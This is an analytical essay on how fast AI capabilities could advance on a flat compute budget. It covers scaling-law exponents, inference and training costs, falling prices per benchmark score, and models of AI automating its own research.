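Ord rearranges the formula to show how much compute a given accuracy requires. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. This is slower than exponential growth, in which compute would multiply by the same factor for each fixed step in accuracy rather than for each doubling. But Ord thinks the difference offers little comfort, because a 20th power is so steep. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow that fast.

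At 5x a year, Kaplan's law lowers the loss by 7.7% annually. At 1.49x a year, it lowers it by 2% (our arithmetic).

### A floor under the error

Kaplan's formula has no lower limit, so with enough compute the loss would approach zero. Real text doesn't allow that, because nobody can always know which word a writer will choose next. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

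L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little training data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team trained to test its results.

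Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer chooses N and D to make the loss as low as possible for a given amount of compute, both error terms shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−κ), with κ = αβ ÷ (α + β)

The published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give κ ≈ 0.154. Halving the part of the loss above the floor then takes 2^(1/κ) ≈ 91 times the compute.

Those exponents turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. The printed formula fitted these points badly. Rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 had distorted the data term by about 13%, and the fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original lead researchers has confirmed. The refit gives α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658 and κ ≈ 0.178, so a halving takes about 49 times the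 compute. The refit deserves more trust than the original. It implies that developers should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Hoffmann's two other methods, whereas the original fit implied about 70.

We calculated the waiting times in the table from the three fits. We counted only growth in physical compute and assumed that developers keep spending the same share on training.

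| Fit, and what it halves | Compute for a halving | Halving at 1.49x a year | Halving at 5x a year | Hundredfold cut at 1.49x | Hundredfold cut at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan: total loss | 1,050,000x | 35 years | 8.6 years | 231 years | 57 years |
| Chinchilla as published: loss above the floor | 91x | 11 years | 2.8 years | 75 years | 19 years |
| Chinchilla refitted: loss above the floor | 49x | 9.7 years | 2.4 years | 65 years | 16 years |

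A flat budget makes the wait for each further gain about four times as long (ln 5 ÷ ln 1.49 ≈ 4.0). This ratio doesn't depend on the exponent, so using a different fit would change the estimated waits but not the fourfold slowdown.

The Chinchilla rows look more favorable than the Kaplan row, but they measure the compute needed to halve only the removable part of the loss. For the Chinchilla model itself, the refitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor and only 0.16 can be removed. Halving the removable part takes 49 times the compute and lowers the total by 4%, while Kaplan's law predicts a 4% cut from only 2.3 times the compute (our calculation). No amount of compute could halve the total, since half of 1.97 is below the floor. This is why Ord says the Chinchilla results make scaling look worse, if anything. He points to the curve of loss against compute, which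 bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed the bend and left it for future work.

The longest waits in the table illustrate how steep the curves are and are not forecasts. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to break down at or before about 10^4 petaflop-days, or roughly 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4 already exceeded that, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Ord's figures. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models because their slopes can differ across ranges of compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

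A hundredfold cut in removable loss would also be almost impossible to observe. We extrapolated the refit to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, Nesov's figure for a model trained on a 2026 system, and calculated that about 0.03 of removable loss would remain. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error for the floor that is also 0.03. Under this formula, the largest models may already be so close to the floor that researchers cannot tell how much removable loss is left, let alone whether someone has removed 99% of it.

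### What larger budgets seemed to buy in 2023

The same argument is easier to picture with programming problems than with loss. In *Scaling AI*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2023) used a curve from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that showed how often models of different sizes solved such problems. To convert compute into dollars, Lohn assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. The rounded results below come from CSET's summary of the report, and the last column is our arithmetic.

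| Training cost at 2023 prices | Generated programs that work | Wait until a flat $100 million a year buys as much compute |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% | none |
| $100 million | about 75% | none |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 5.8 years |
| $1 trillion | about 90% | 23 years |

The first tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points, the next adds five, and the last ten points take a thousandfold increase. Going from $100 million to $1 trillion multiplies the compute by 10,000 and reduces failures from a quarter of attempts to a tenth. The last two rows are extrapolations beyond OpenAI's data.

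These estimates were already out of date when they appeared, as Lohn knew. Users had reached 94.4% on the same test by adapting GPT-4 with better techniques for programming, a higher score than that of the hypothetical trillion-dollar model. The table therefore shows what compute alone would have achieved if everyone had kept using it in the same way.

Lohn was less successful in judging the industry's interest in larger models. He saw early signs that diminishing returns were weakening it, and cited OpenAI's statement that it was not training a GPT-5. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and the leading developers have kept spending more on larger training runs despite diminishing returns, presumably because they judged even small improvements worth the price.

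### Better methods and the shape of the curve

Ord considers the objection that methods improve as well. He cites an Epoch AI estimate from the time that algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given result by about three each year. In his view, this doesn't solve the problem with the scaling law, because it lowers the constant in front of the formula without changing the exponent. The compute needed for further gains still grows exponentially, even if every step takes a third as much.

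That is a fair description of the curve, but the wait for each gain also depends on how fast methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold every year, that helps as much as tripling compute every year. At that rate, effective compute under a fixed annual budget would grow 1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5x a year. Halving the loss under Kaplan's law would then take about nine years instead of 35, and halving the removable loss under the original Chinchilla fit would take about three instead of 11 (our arithmetic). In Whitfill and colleagues' model, however, methods would improve more slowly under a fixed budget.

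Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, builds a formula around this point. Lu separates logical compute, the amount of work that a scaling law refers to, from the physical resources needed to carry it out. Better chips raise the amount of logical compute that each unit of resources delivers, and so do lower-precision arithmetic, models that activate only some of their parameters, and software that keeps the chips busy. If this efficiency doubles r times a year and the physical budget is the same every year, then after t years the developer has accumulated

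C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(rt) − 1) ÷ (r ln 2))

where C₀ is the logical compute that a year's budget delivers at the starting efficiency. Raising C(t) ÷ C₀ to the power −κ gives the share of the removable loss that is left.

Lu counts resources as energy, but the formula works as well for dollars. A growth factor of 1.49 corresponds to r ≈ 0.575. With the published Chinchilla exponents, the removable loss would halve in about nine years. This is slightly sooner than in the table because Lu's formula adds up the compute of all the years, as if developers could use it all to train one model. If efficiency never improved, the same halving would take 90 years, and a hundredfold cut would take about ten trillion years instead of 73 (our calculations). This supports the claim in Lu's title, since nearly all progress on a flat budget comes from efficiency gains.

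Lu does not settle how large those gains will be, but gives two historical examples. Researchers halved the compute needed for one image-recognition task every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which is 0.75 doublings in efficiency a year. The cost of answering questions at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years, or 4.1 doublings a year. Lu warns that the two rates are not comparable. The second also measures how quickly an existing level of ability became cheap to use, so it cannot be used in the formula as the rate at which training a better model gets cheaper.

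Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts that returns diminish but saw no reason for investors to stop. In *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Every tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence, and a fixed annual budget would add about a quarter as much each year as compute growing 5x does. But Altman also holds that steady increases in intelligence bring more than exponential increases in social and economic value, so he and Ord disagree mainly about how much each step is worth. Altman's measure of intelligence, like the ECI, has no natural zero, so "a hundred times as intelligent" has no meaning on it.

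### Paying on every use

Ord thinks that reasoning models, the source of much of the progress since late 2024, have worsened the economics because they rely more on inference. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time somebody asks a question.

He explains the difference in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. A company can try to get the benefit of ten times more pre-training (the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text) by letting the model think longer, but every use then costs about ten times as much. Pre-training a larger model also raises the cost of each use, but less steeply. Lohn calculates from the Chinchilla results that a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs only ten times as much to run.

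Suppose that AI needs two more steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each worth about a hundredfold increase in compute, before it transforms the economy. If developers made both steps through longer thinking, Ord says, a system that might have cost a dollar an hour would cost $10,000 an hour, and hardly anyone would use it. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, which predates reasoning models, made a similar comparison between inference and training. It put the gain from one to three orders of magnitude of extra inference compute at about the same as the gain from one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute.

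Ord doubts that reinforcement learning offers a cheaper way to improve models. He compared the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart, each of which covers roughly a hundredfold range of compute. Extra inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second line is roughly half as steep, he concluded that reinforcement learning compute must grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100-fold more inference. He also estimates that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of this training than in pre-training. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted that gains from reinforcement learning would prove unsustainable and that developers would return in part to pre-training.

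Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers both arguments. Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5–10x a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, the total cost fell by a factor of about three over those eight months. At the faster end of Epoch AI's range, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

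Epoch AI replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is too limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Slopes also depend on the training method. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, an improved recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common older one. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the total cost.

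Ord and Epoch AI disagree less about price than their exchange suggests. In the podcast, Ord says that he doesn't expect high costs to last forever, and that AI would spread as fast as it became cheaper. Epoch AI acknowledges that the rapid fall in costs it describes might slow, since very small models may never be good at general work and models trained to copy larger ones tend to be brittle. It also suspects that benchmarks overstate the abilities of these copies. If costs kept falling 5–10x a year, Ord's 10,000-fold penalty would disappear in four to six years. If cheaper chips were the only source of savings, it would take 23 years (our arithmetic). So on a fixed budget, how long the penalty lasts depends mostly on how fast methods improve.

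It is also unclear how much of the rising bill reflects inefficiency. Ord argues in one essay that the cost of AI agents may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks they can do, though he told a commenter that the data showed only weak evidence of a noisy trend. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a bill can also grow because the AI is doing a larger job. An agent that spends twice as much on a task twice as long is no less efficient. Redwood concludes that most recent progress probably does not come from the kind of inference scaling that would become unaffordable.

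Even so, someone who always wants the best model may have to pay more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a computing shortage will raise the price of frontier access while everyday users move to smaller models, which would soon match today's best. On a fixed budget, Ord's argument is therefore stronger for the frontier than for abilities that AI already has.

### Whether loss is the right scale

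The most important reply to Ord is that people value a model for what it can do, not for its loss. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute rose about 5,000-fold. Under Kaplan's law, that lowers the loss by only 35% (our calculation, and well outside the range the law was fitted to). Yet GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, while GPT-4 could solve most of the programming problems in Lohn's table. If such a small fall in loss can accompany such a large gain in usefulness, the time it takes to halve the loss is a poor guide to how long better AI will take.

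Kaplan and colleagues made this reply in the paper that Ord criticises. They warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide large changes in what a model can do, just as an economy's steady growth doesn't reveal the inventions behind it. They also used a thought experiment to show how arbitrary the scale is. If random tokens were added to the text that models have to predict, every model's loss would rise by the same amount, since nobody can predict randomness. Halving the total loss would then be harder, although the models would be as capable as before. They argued that the distance above the unavoidable loss is a better measure, and that even a small reduction in it could bring a significant gain in ability.

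One explanation is that small gains in reliability can compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of tasks with 100 independent steps. At 99.5% it completes 61%. Lohn describes the same effect in multiplication, where a model gets no credit unless every digit is right, so a small improvement per digit can look like a sudden new skill. Ord himself has proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need for the task. If he is right, halving the failure rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate.

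Measurements also show that task length responds to compute far more strongly than loss does. Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times the training compute, with the same methods, multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. By our arithmetic, the same increase lowers the total loss by 11% on Kaplan's law and the removable loss by 30–34% on the two Chinchilla fits. Modest errors in the horizon figure would not close this gap.

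This reply weakens Ord's numbers more than his general point. If the horizon follows a power law, each doubling of the horizon still requires multiplying compute by a constant factor, though a much smaller one. Some evidence suggests that scaling can disappoint on practical measures too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord cites press reports that GPT-4.5, trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, disappointed OpenAI, and notes that the company announced the model's retirement soon after releasing it. He grants that people disagree about how good the model was. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought people were probably right to expect pre-training to stall but probably wrong to expect AI progress to stall, because developers found other things to scale.

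Ord concedes that the benefits of AI may grow much faster with resources than the technical measures do. He accepts in *The Scaling Paradox* that profits could even grow faster than spending, which would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can. A commenter in the discussion thread questioned him about this, using METR's time horizons as an example. If a task's value is the human wages it saves, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, and doubling the horizon isn't worthwhile if it more than doubles the compute bill. The commenter thought this was too simple and asked whether anyone had evidence of how a model's value changes with its abilities. A company that could replace a whole project team might pay far more than the value of the hours saved, but a longer horizon might also add little if people still had to check every result.

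## The view that a flat budget still goes far because everything gets cheaper

Ord's complaint is about the frontier, where each improvement takes far more compute than the one before. AI that already exists gets cheaper to run every year, even if nobody raises the budget. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) calculate that a job done by AI today could cost about a millionth as much in ten years. Their report is mainly about what might follow human-level AI, but this calculation does not depend on anyone building such AI.

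### A billion-dollar job for under $1,000

Genewein and colleagues multiply three growth factors. Better manufacturing has raised the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5x a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5x a year over the last decade. Algorithmic progress has contributed about 3x a year. The product is 11.25x a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10x, or a ten-billion-fold increase over a decade.

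They then consider someone who doubts that investment can keep growing. Without that growth, the remaining gain is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5x a year, which they state cautiously as at least 4x. Over ten years, 4x a year compounds to 4^10, or about 1.05 million. Freezing investment makes the decade's gain roughly 10,000 times smaller, but still leaves a millionfold gain. At that rate, an AI workload that uses $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

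If costs fall 4x a year, a hundredfold fall takes about 3.3 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 4), so three fit in a decade, and the billion-dollar job would then cost about $1,000. The result is sensitive to rounding, since at the unrounded 4.5x the same job would cost less than $300 (our arithmetic).

Genewein and colleagues expect cheap, interchangeable AI work to change the economy much as mechanical industrialisation did, even if the best models improve little from here. They imagine that almost anyone could pay a few dollars for a run like the one that recently translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They think some version of this is highly plausible even if their numbers are wrong by a few orders of magnitude.

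### What the price records show

The 3x for algorithms draws on Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, who measured what it costs to reach a given benchmark score. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on the test by the lowest price that any provider charged, taken from archived price lists for April 2024 to November 2025. Counting the whole bill matters because a reasoning model can charge little per token and still be expensive if it produces a great many of them. They then fitted

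log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time

where logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient b₂ gives the yearly change in cost for an unchanged score. They excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible buyer would not choose it.

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, the cost fell 5.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 11.5x. On competition mathematics it fell 11.7x a year. On software engineering it fell 4.7x a year, but that estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes no fall.

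A price can also fall because a seller accepts a smaller profit. To separate that from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues used prices for open models, which sell at close to the cost of the hardware because any provider can run them. Prices for these models fell 4.6x a year on the science exam and 4.7x on mathematics. Dividing out the fall in hardware costs, which they put at 30% a year, leaves about 3x a year from better algorithms.

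Genewein and colleagues multiply that 3x by 1.5x for hardware, which gives almost the same figure that Gundlach and colleagues started with. Their 4x a year is in effect the recent fall in the price of open models, extended for ten years. The 90% interval for that fall on the science exam runs from 2.2x to 9.6x a year, which compounds over a decade to between about 2,600-fold and about seven-billion-fold (our arithmetic). The estimate also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included the open models that better and cheaper ones had already overtaken, the fall on the science exam was only 1.2x a year. They suggest that the makers of those models were aiming at other things, such as speed.

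Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, reports a faster fall in prices, based on work with Luke Emberson at Epoch AI. Prices fell about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the method finds the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts that fall at roughly 725-fold.

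That example shows how fast prices fall when an ability is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs fall about 66% a quarter when a level of performance first appears and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75x a year at first and 4.7x a year later (our arithmetic). One possible reason is that sellers can charge more for a new ability until competitors catch up. A job that people keep running for a decade would spend most of that time in the slower phase, so 4x is a better rate to extrapolate than 13x. Even the slower rate rests on a short record, since Epoch AI tracked costs only from 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Developers may also tune models to well-known tests, in which case the cost of reaching a score would fall faster than the cost of doing comparable work.

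Estimates of how fast the price per token falls vary even more. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark score, and cautioned that the fastest declines might not last. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to the extra tokens newer models use.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu built an index like those statistical agencies use for computers, comparing list prices across all the models on sale after adjusting for their measured ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 10% to 59%), with all of the decline coming in 2025.

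Zhu's index differs from the others partly because it gives every listed model equal weight, including models that few people buy. For 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025, a related index fell by a factor of 7 a year unweighted and by more than 20 when weighted by use. Zhu also notes that discounts have grown, so the prices buyers actually paid probably fell faster than list prices.

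The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, made the stronger claim that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. This would have been a serious problem for the DeepMind calculation. But the comparison depended on a seven-month window for estimating both indices. Two of Zhu's three ways of calculating the uncertainty could not rule out that the two prices had fallen equally fast, and with a 13-month window the price per task fell faster than the price per token. Zhu has since withdrawn the claim, saying the data do not establish it.

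| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | benchmark score | 11.7x | 1.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | benchmark score | 5.3x | 2.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models | benchmark score | 4.6–4.7x | 3.0 years |
| Roodman, average | benchmark score | 13x | 1.8 years |
| Roodman, after two years | benchmark score | 4.7x | 3.0 years |
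| Zhu, all listed models | measured ability, per token | 1.7x | 9.0 years |

We calculated the last column ourselves. The estimates based on the cheapest model at a given score best match the DeepMind question, since a buyer with an old job to do can switch to whichever model does it most cheaply. They support a rate of about 4x, at least for the recent past. All of them come from years when developers' training budgets were growing several-fold, so they don't show whether methods would improve as fast without that growth.

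### The best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues found that, over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on each of their three benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year. Successive record-holders were larger and reasoned for longer. This can happen even as prices fall. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next percentage point on a benchmark takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

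A customer with a fixed budget can therefore buy 5–10 times as much of last year's level of performance this year, but can afford only a third to an eighteenth as many questions if they insist on the top-performing model.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores improve when the cost of running the test stays the same. Among the best-value models, the logit of the score on GPQA Diamond rose by 0.68 a year at constant cost and by 1.30 a year when cost could vary. A rise of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds of a right answer. By our calculation, if a model gets half the questions right, a model a year later would get about 66% right for the same money, or 79% if spending per question followed its usual upward trend. Higher spending therefore accounts for about half of the progress on this test.

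Holding cost fixed makes much less difference in the other two subjects, lowering the yearly gain from 2.6 to 2.2 on mathematics and from 1.1 to 0.89 on software engineering. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning helped most in those subjects, since it can improve a model without directly making each use more expensive. Controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that set records on the science exam, but seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

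Redwood Research reaches a more optimistic result for time horizons. It measured the length of tasks an AI can complete at least half the time for no more than a set fraction of what a human would charge, and found that this affordable horizon has grown just as fast as the ordinary one. Models pass few long tasks, probably the ones that happen to be cheap, so the result does not show that they handle long tasks efficiently. Redwood replies that only successes lengthen the horizon, and successes have stayed affordable. However, its limit is looser than a fixed sum per task, because the AI can spend more on longer tasks, which cost more in human wages.

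### From cheaper tasks to harder ones

A hundredfold fall in an AI's running costs makes the tasks it can already do cheaper, but it does not make the AI a hundred times more capable. If no model can design a working drug for some disease today, cheaper attempts help only if making more of them would eventually produce one.

The results from earlier sections show how far apart the two kinds of progress can be. Suppose that effective training compute also grows 4x a year on a flat budget, and that those results hold well outside the range of their data. After ten years:

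| Measure | Change from a millionfold gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed task | about a millionth of today's |
| Time horizon, on the slope that Whitfill and colleagues found | about 500 times longer |
| Prediction error, on Kaplan's law | half of today's |

On the same assumptions, a hundredfold longer time horizon would take about 7.4 years, compared with 3.3 years for a hundredfold fall in cost (our calculations). That is still within a decade, but the estimate relies on a slope measured on two model families and on methods continuing to improve at 3x a year.

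Harder tasks also tend to use up some of the savings because, as Epoch AI accepts, they often need more steps. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that actual costs may fall less than their calculation suggests if much useful work turns out to need larger models. They single out contests such as cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use far more of it, and where last year's model may be useless against this year's.

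They are equally clear that running more copies of a model "would not increase an individual model's intelligence". Extra copies are most useful when the work splits into independent parts. A million copies could read a million medical records almost as quickly as one copy reads one. But if a tenth of a project consists of steps that must happen in order, a million copies can finish it at most ten times as fast as one copy (our arithmetic).

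Copies can also help by making more attempts. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a certain proof each time it tries, a million independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, and a program could check them. More copies don't help if the model has no chance of finding the answer, or if nobody can tell which of the million answers is correct. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that in search generally, extra computing power alone fails on nearly all serious problems, including chess, and that the large advances came from better ways of deciding where to look.

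### Turning quantity into ability

Still, developers could spend some of their savings on training larger models rather than running more copies. They could also let models reason for longer, or organise many of them into groups that do what no single model can.

Longer reasoning is the easiest of these to demonstrate. A hundredfold increase in inference raised o1's score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80%. If inference becomes 4x cheaper each year, the longer reasoning would cost no more after 3.3 years than the shorter reasoning does now, so a budget that is too small for it today could pay for it then.

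Organised groups of AIs could achieve more, though the evidence is thinner. Genewein and colleagues compare such groups to research institutions, which solve problems that no single polymath could. AI agents might specialise, share what they learn almost instantly and work under a manager that can communicate with all of them at once. Genewein and colleagues argue that millions of human-level AIs, each running much faster than today's, would surely amount to more than human-level AI, even if no individual AI were any cleverer.

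That argument is persuasive about human-level AI, which Genewein and colleagues define as AI that performs about as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. It is weaker for a budget frozen today. They report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough to reach that level, and a group of agents that all lack the same skill may still lack it as a group. Human organisations benefit from having members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open research question whether copies of one model can benefit in the same way when given different instructions.

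The savings are also limited, however the developer divides them. On Lohn's figures, a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs ten times as much to run. If the developer also let that model reason 100 times longer, each copy would cost 1,000 times as much to run. If running costs fell 4x a year for ten years, a flat budget would run about a million times as many copies of today's model, or about 1,000 times as many copies of the larger model with longer reasoning (our arithmetic). The second option may well be a better use of the money, but a forecast cannot include both the million copies and the larger model with longer reasoning.

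Genewein and colleagues leave open what these choices would add up to. They write that continued exponential growth in effective compute may bring "linear or exponential growth in frontier AI capabilities, or anything in-between". If Ord is right about diminishing returns, growth of 4x a year produces steady, unspectacular progress, but if ability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows 4x a year. They also consider growth faster than exponential, which could happen if AI sped up AI research.

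They cite the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence that progress has recently been faster than linear. The report found that scores on many benchmarks were rising faster and reaching their maximum. But a benchmark runs from 0% to 100%, so a model can go from failing it to nearly perfect without becoming many times more able. The scores also rose while investment was growing about 2.5x a year, so we can't infer from them how much of that pace would remain if spending stopped growing.

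## The view that AI will speed up its own research on fixed hardware

The estimates so far mostly assume that people do the research. If AI did it, better methods would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, which would then find still better methods. This feedback loop is the main reason to think that a fixed annual budget might hardly slow AI progress.

Genewein and colleagues point out that such a loop could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, such growth reaches infinity on a finite date. In practice something runs short first and growth slows, forming an S-curve, but nobody knows how far AI research could go before that happened.

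### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

The research-ideas equation from Whitfill and colleagues' model needs only one change. Let R be the total research input, and suppose AI supplies all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If methods that double training efficiency (A) also let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, R rises in proportion to A, which gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ ∝ A^(1−β) × A^λ

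growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

As before, λ is how strongly extra research input speeds up progress and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller, so progress either accelerates or fades. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, meaning that doubling research input more than doubles efficiency.

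*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a toy example. A set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers, but each doubling needs more papers than the last: three times as many in one version of the example and 1.5 times as many in the other. We added the fourth row.

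| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, rising 1.5x each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the first (r ≈ 0.63), they get harder faster than the workforce grows, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the second (r ≈ 1.7), the workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the toy model reaches infinity after eight months.

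The feedback loop can bring a lot of progress even if it fades. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software efficiency doubles in the first month after AI takes over all AI research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They think the best AI systems now improve by roughly that much in a year, including the effects of growing budgets and better chips. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the same gain takes about ten weeks.

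These doubling times don't account for the effort duplicated when many researchers work at once, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Millions of copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do.

### Forethought's estimate of the return

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

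| Field | Estimated return r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8–2.4) |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They calculated the last figure themselves by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. They advise treating it with particular caution.

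They then adjust these figures for two omissions. Gains from fine-tuning and from the software around a model multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Including new abilities, and not only old ones achieved with less computing power, might raise it by another factor of two. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress on fixed hardware, is "at least decently likely" once AI can do all AI research.

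The conclusion depends on the upward adjustments, which are judgements. Without them, halving the image-recognition figure to allow for fixed hardware would give r = 0.7, which is on the fading side (our arithmetic). How much to reduce the figure for fixed hardware is just as uncertain, because it depends on whether extra AI labour can make up for limited experiments.

Any acceleration must also end eventually, because there is presumably a limit to what fixed hardware can do, and r would fall to zero at that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above the first AI that can do all the research. Training such an AI would probably take many times more computation than a human brain performs as a person grows up, which suggests that training could be made more efficient.

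Eth and Davidson also expect progress to speed up sharply at the start. In 2025, the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems might be very inefficient. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency would double every month or two, instead of every six months as they estimate it does now.

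### Whether training runs would hold the loop back

The largest models take months to train. If every generation of AI researchers had to wait for a full training run before it could improve on itself, doublings could not happen within days.

Eth and Davidson answer that some improvements don't need such a run. Developers can change how they prompt a model, fine-tune it briefly or improve the software that lets it use tools. They can also shorten the runs. If training takes two months and better methods make it 30 times as efficient, the developer could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If this happens with each generation, training time shrinks towards zero.

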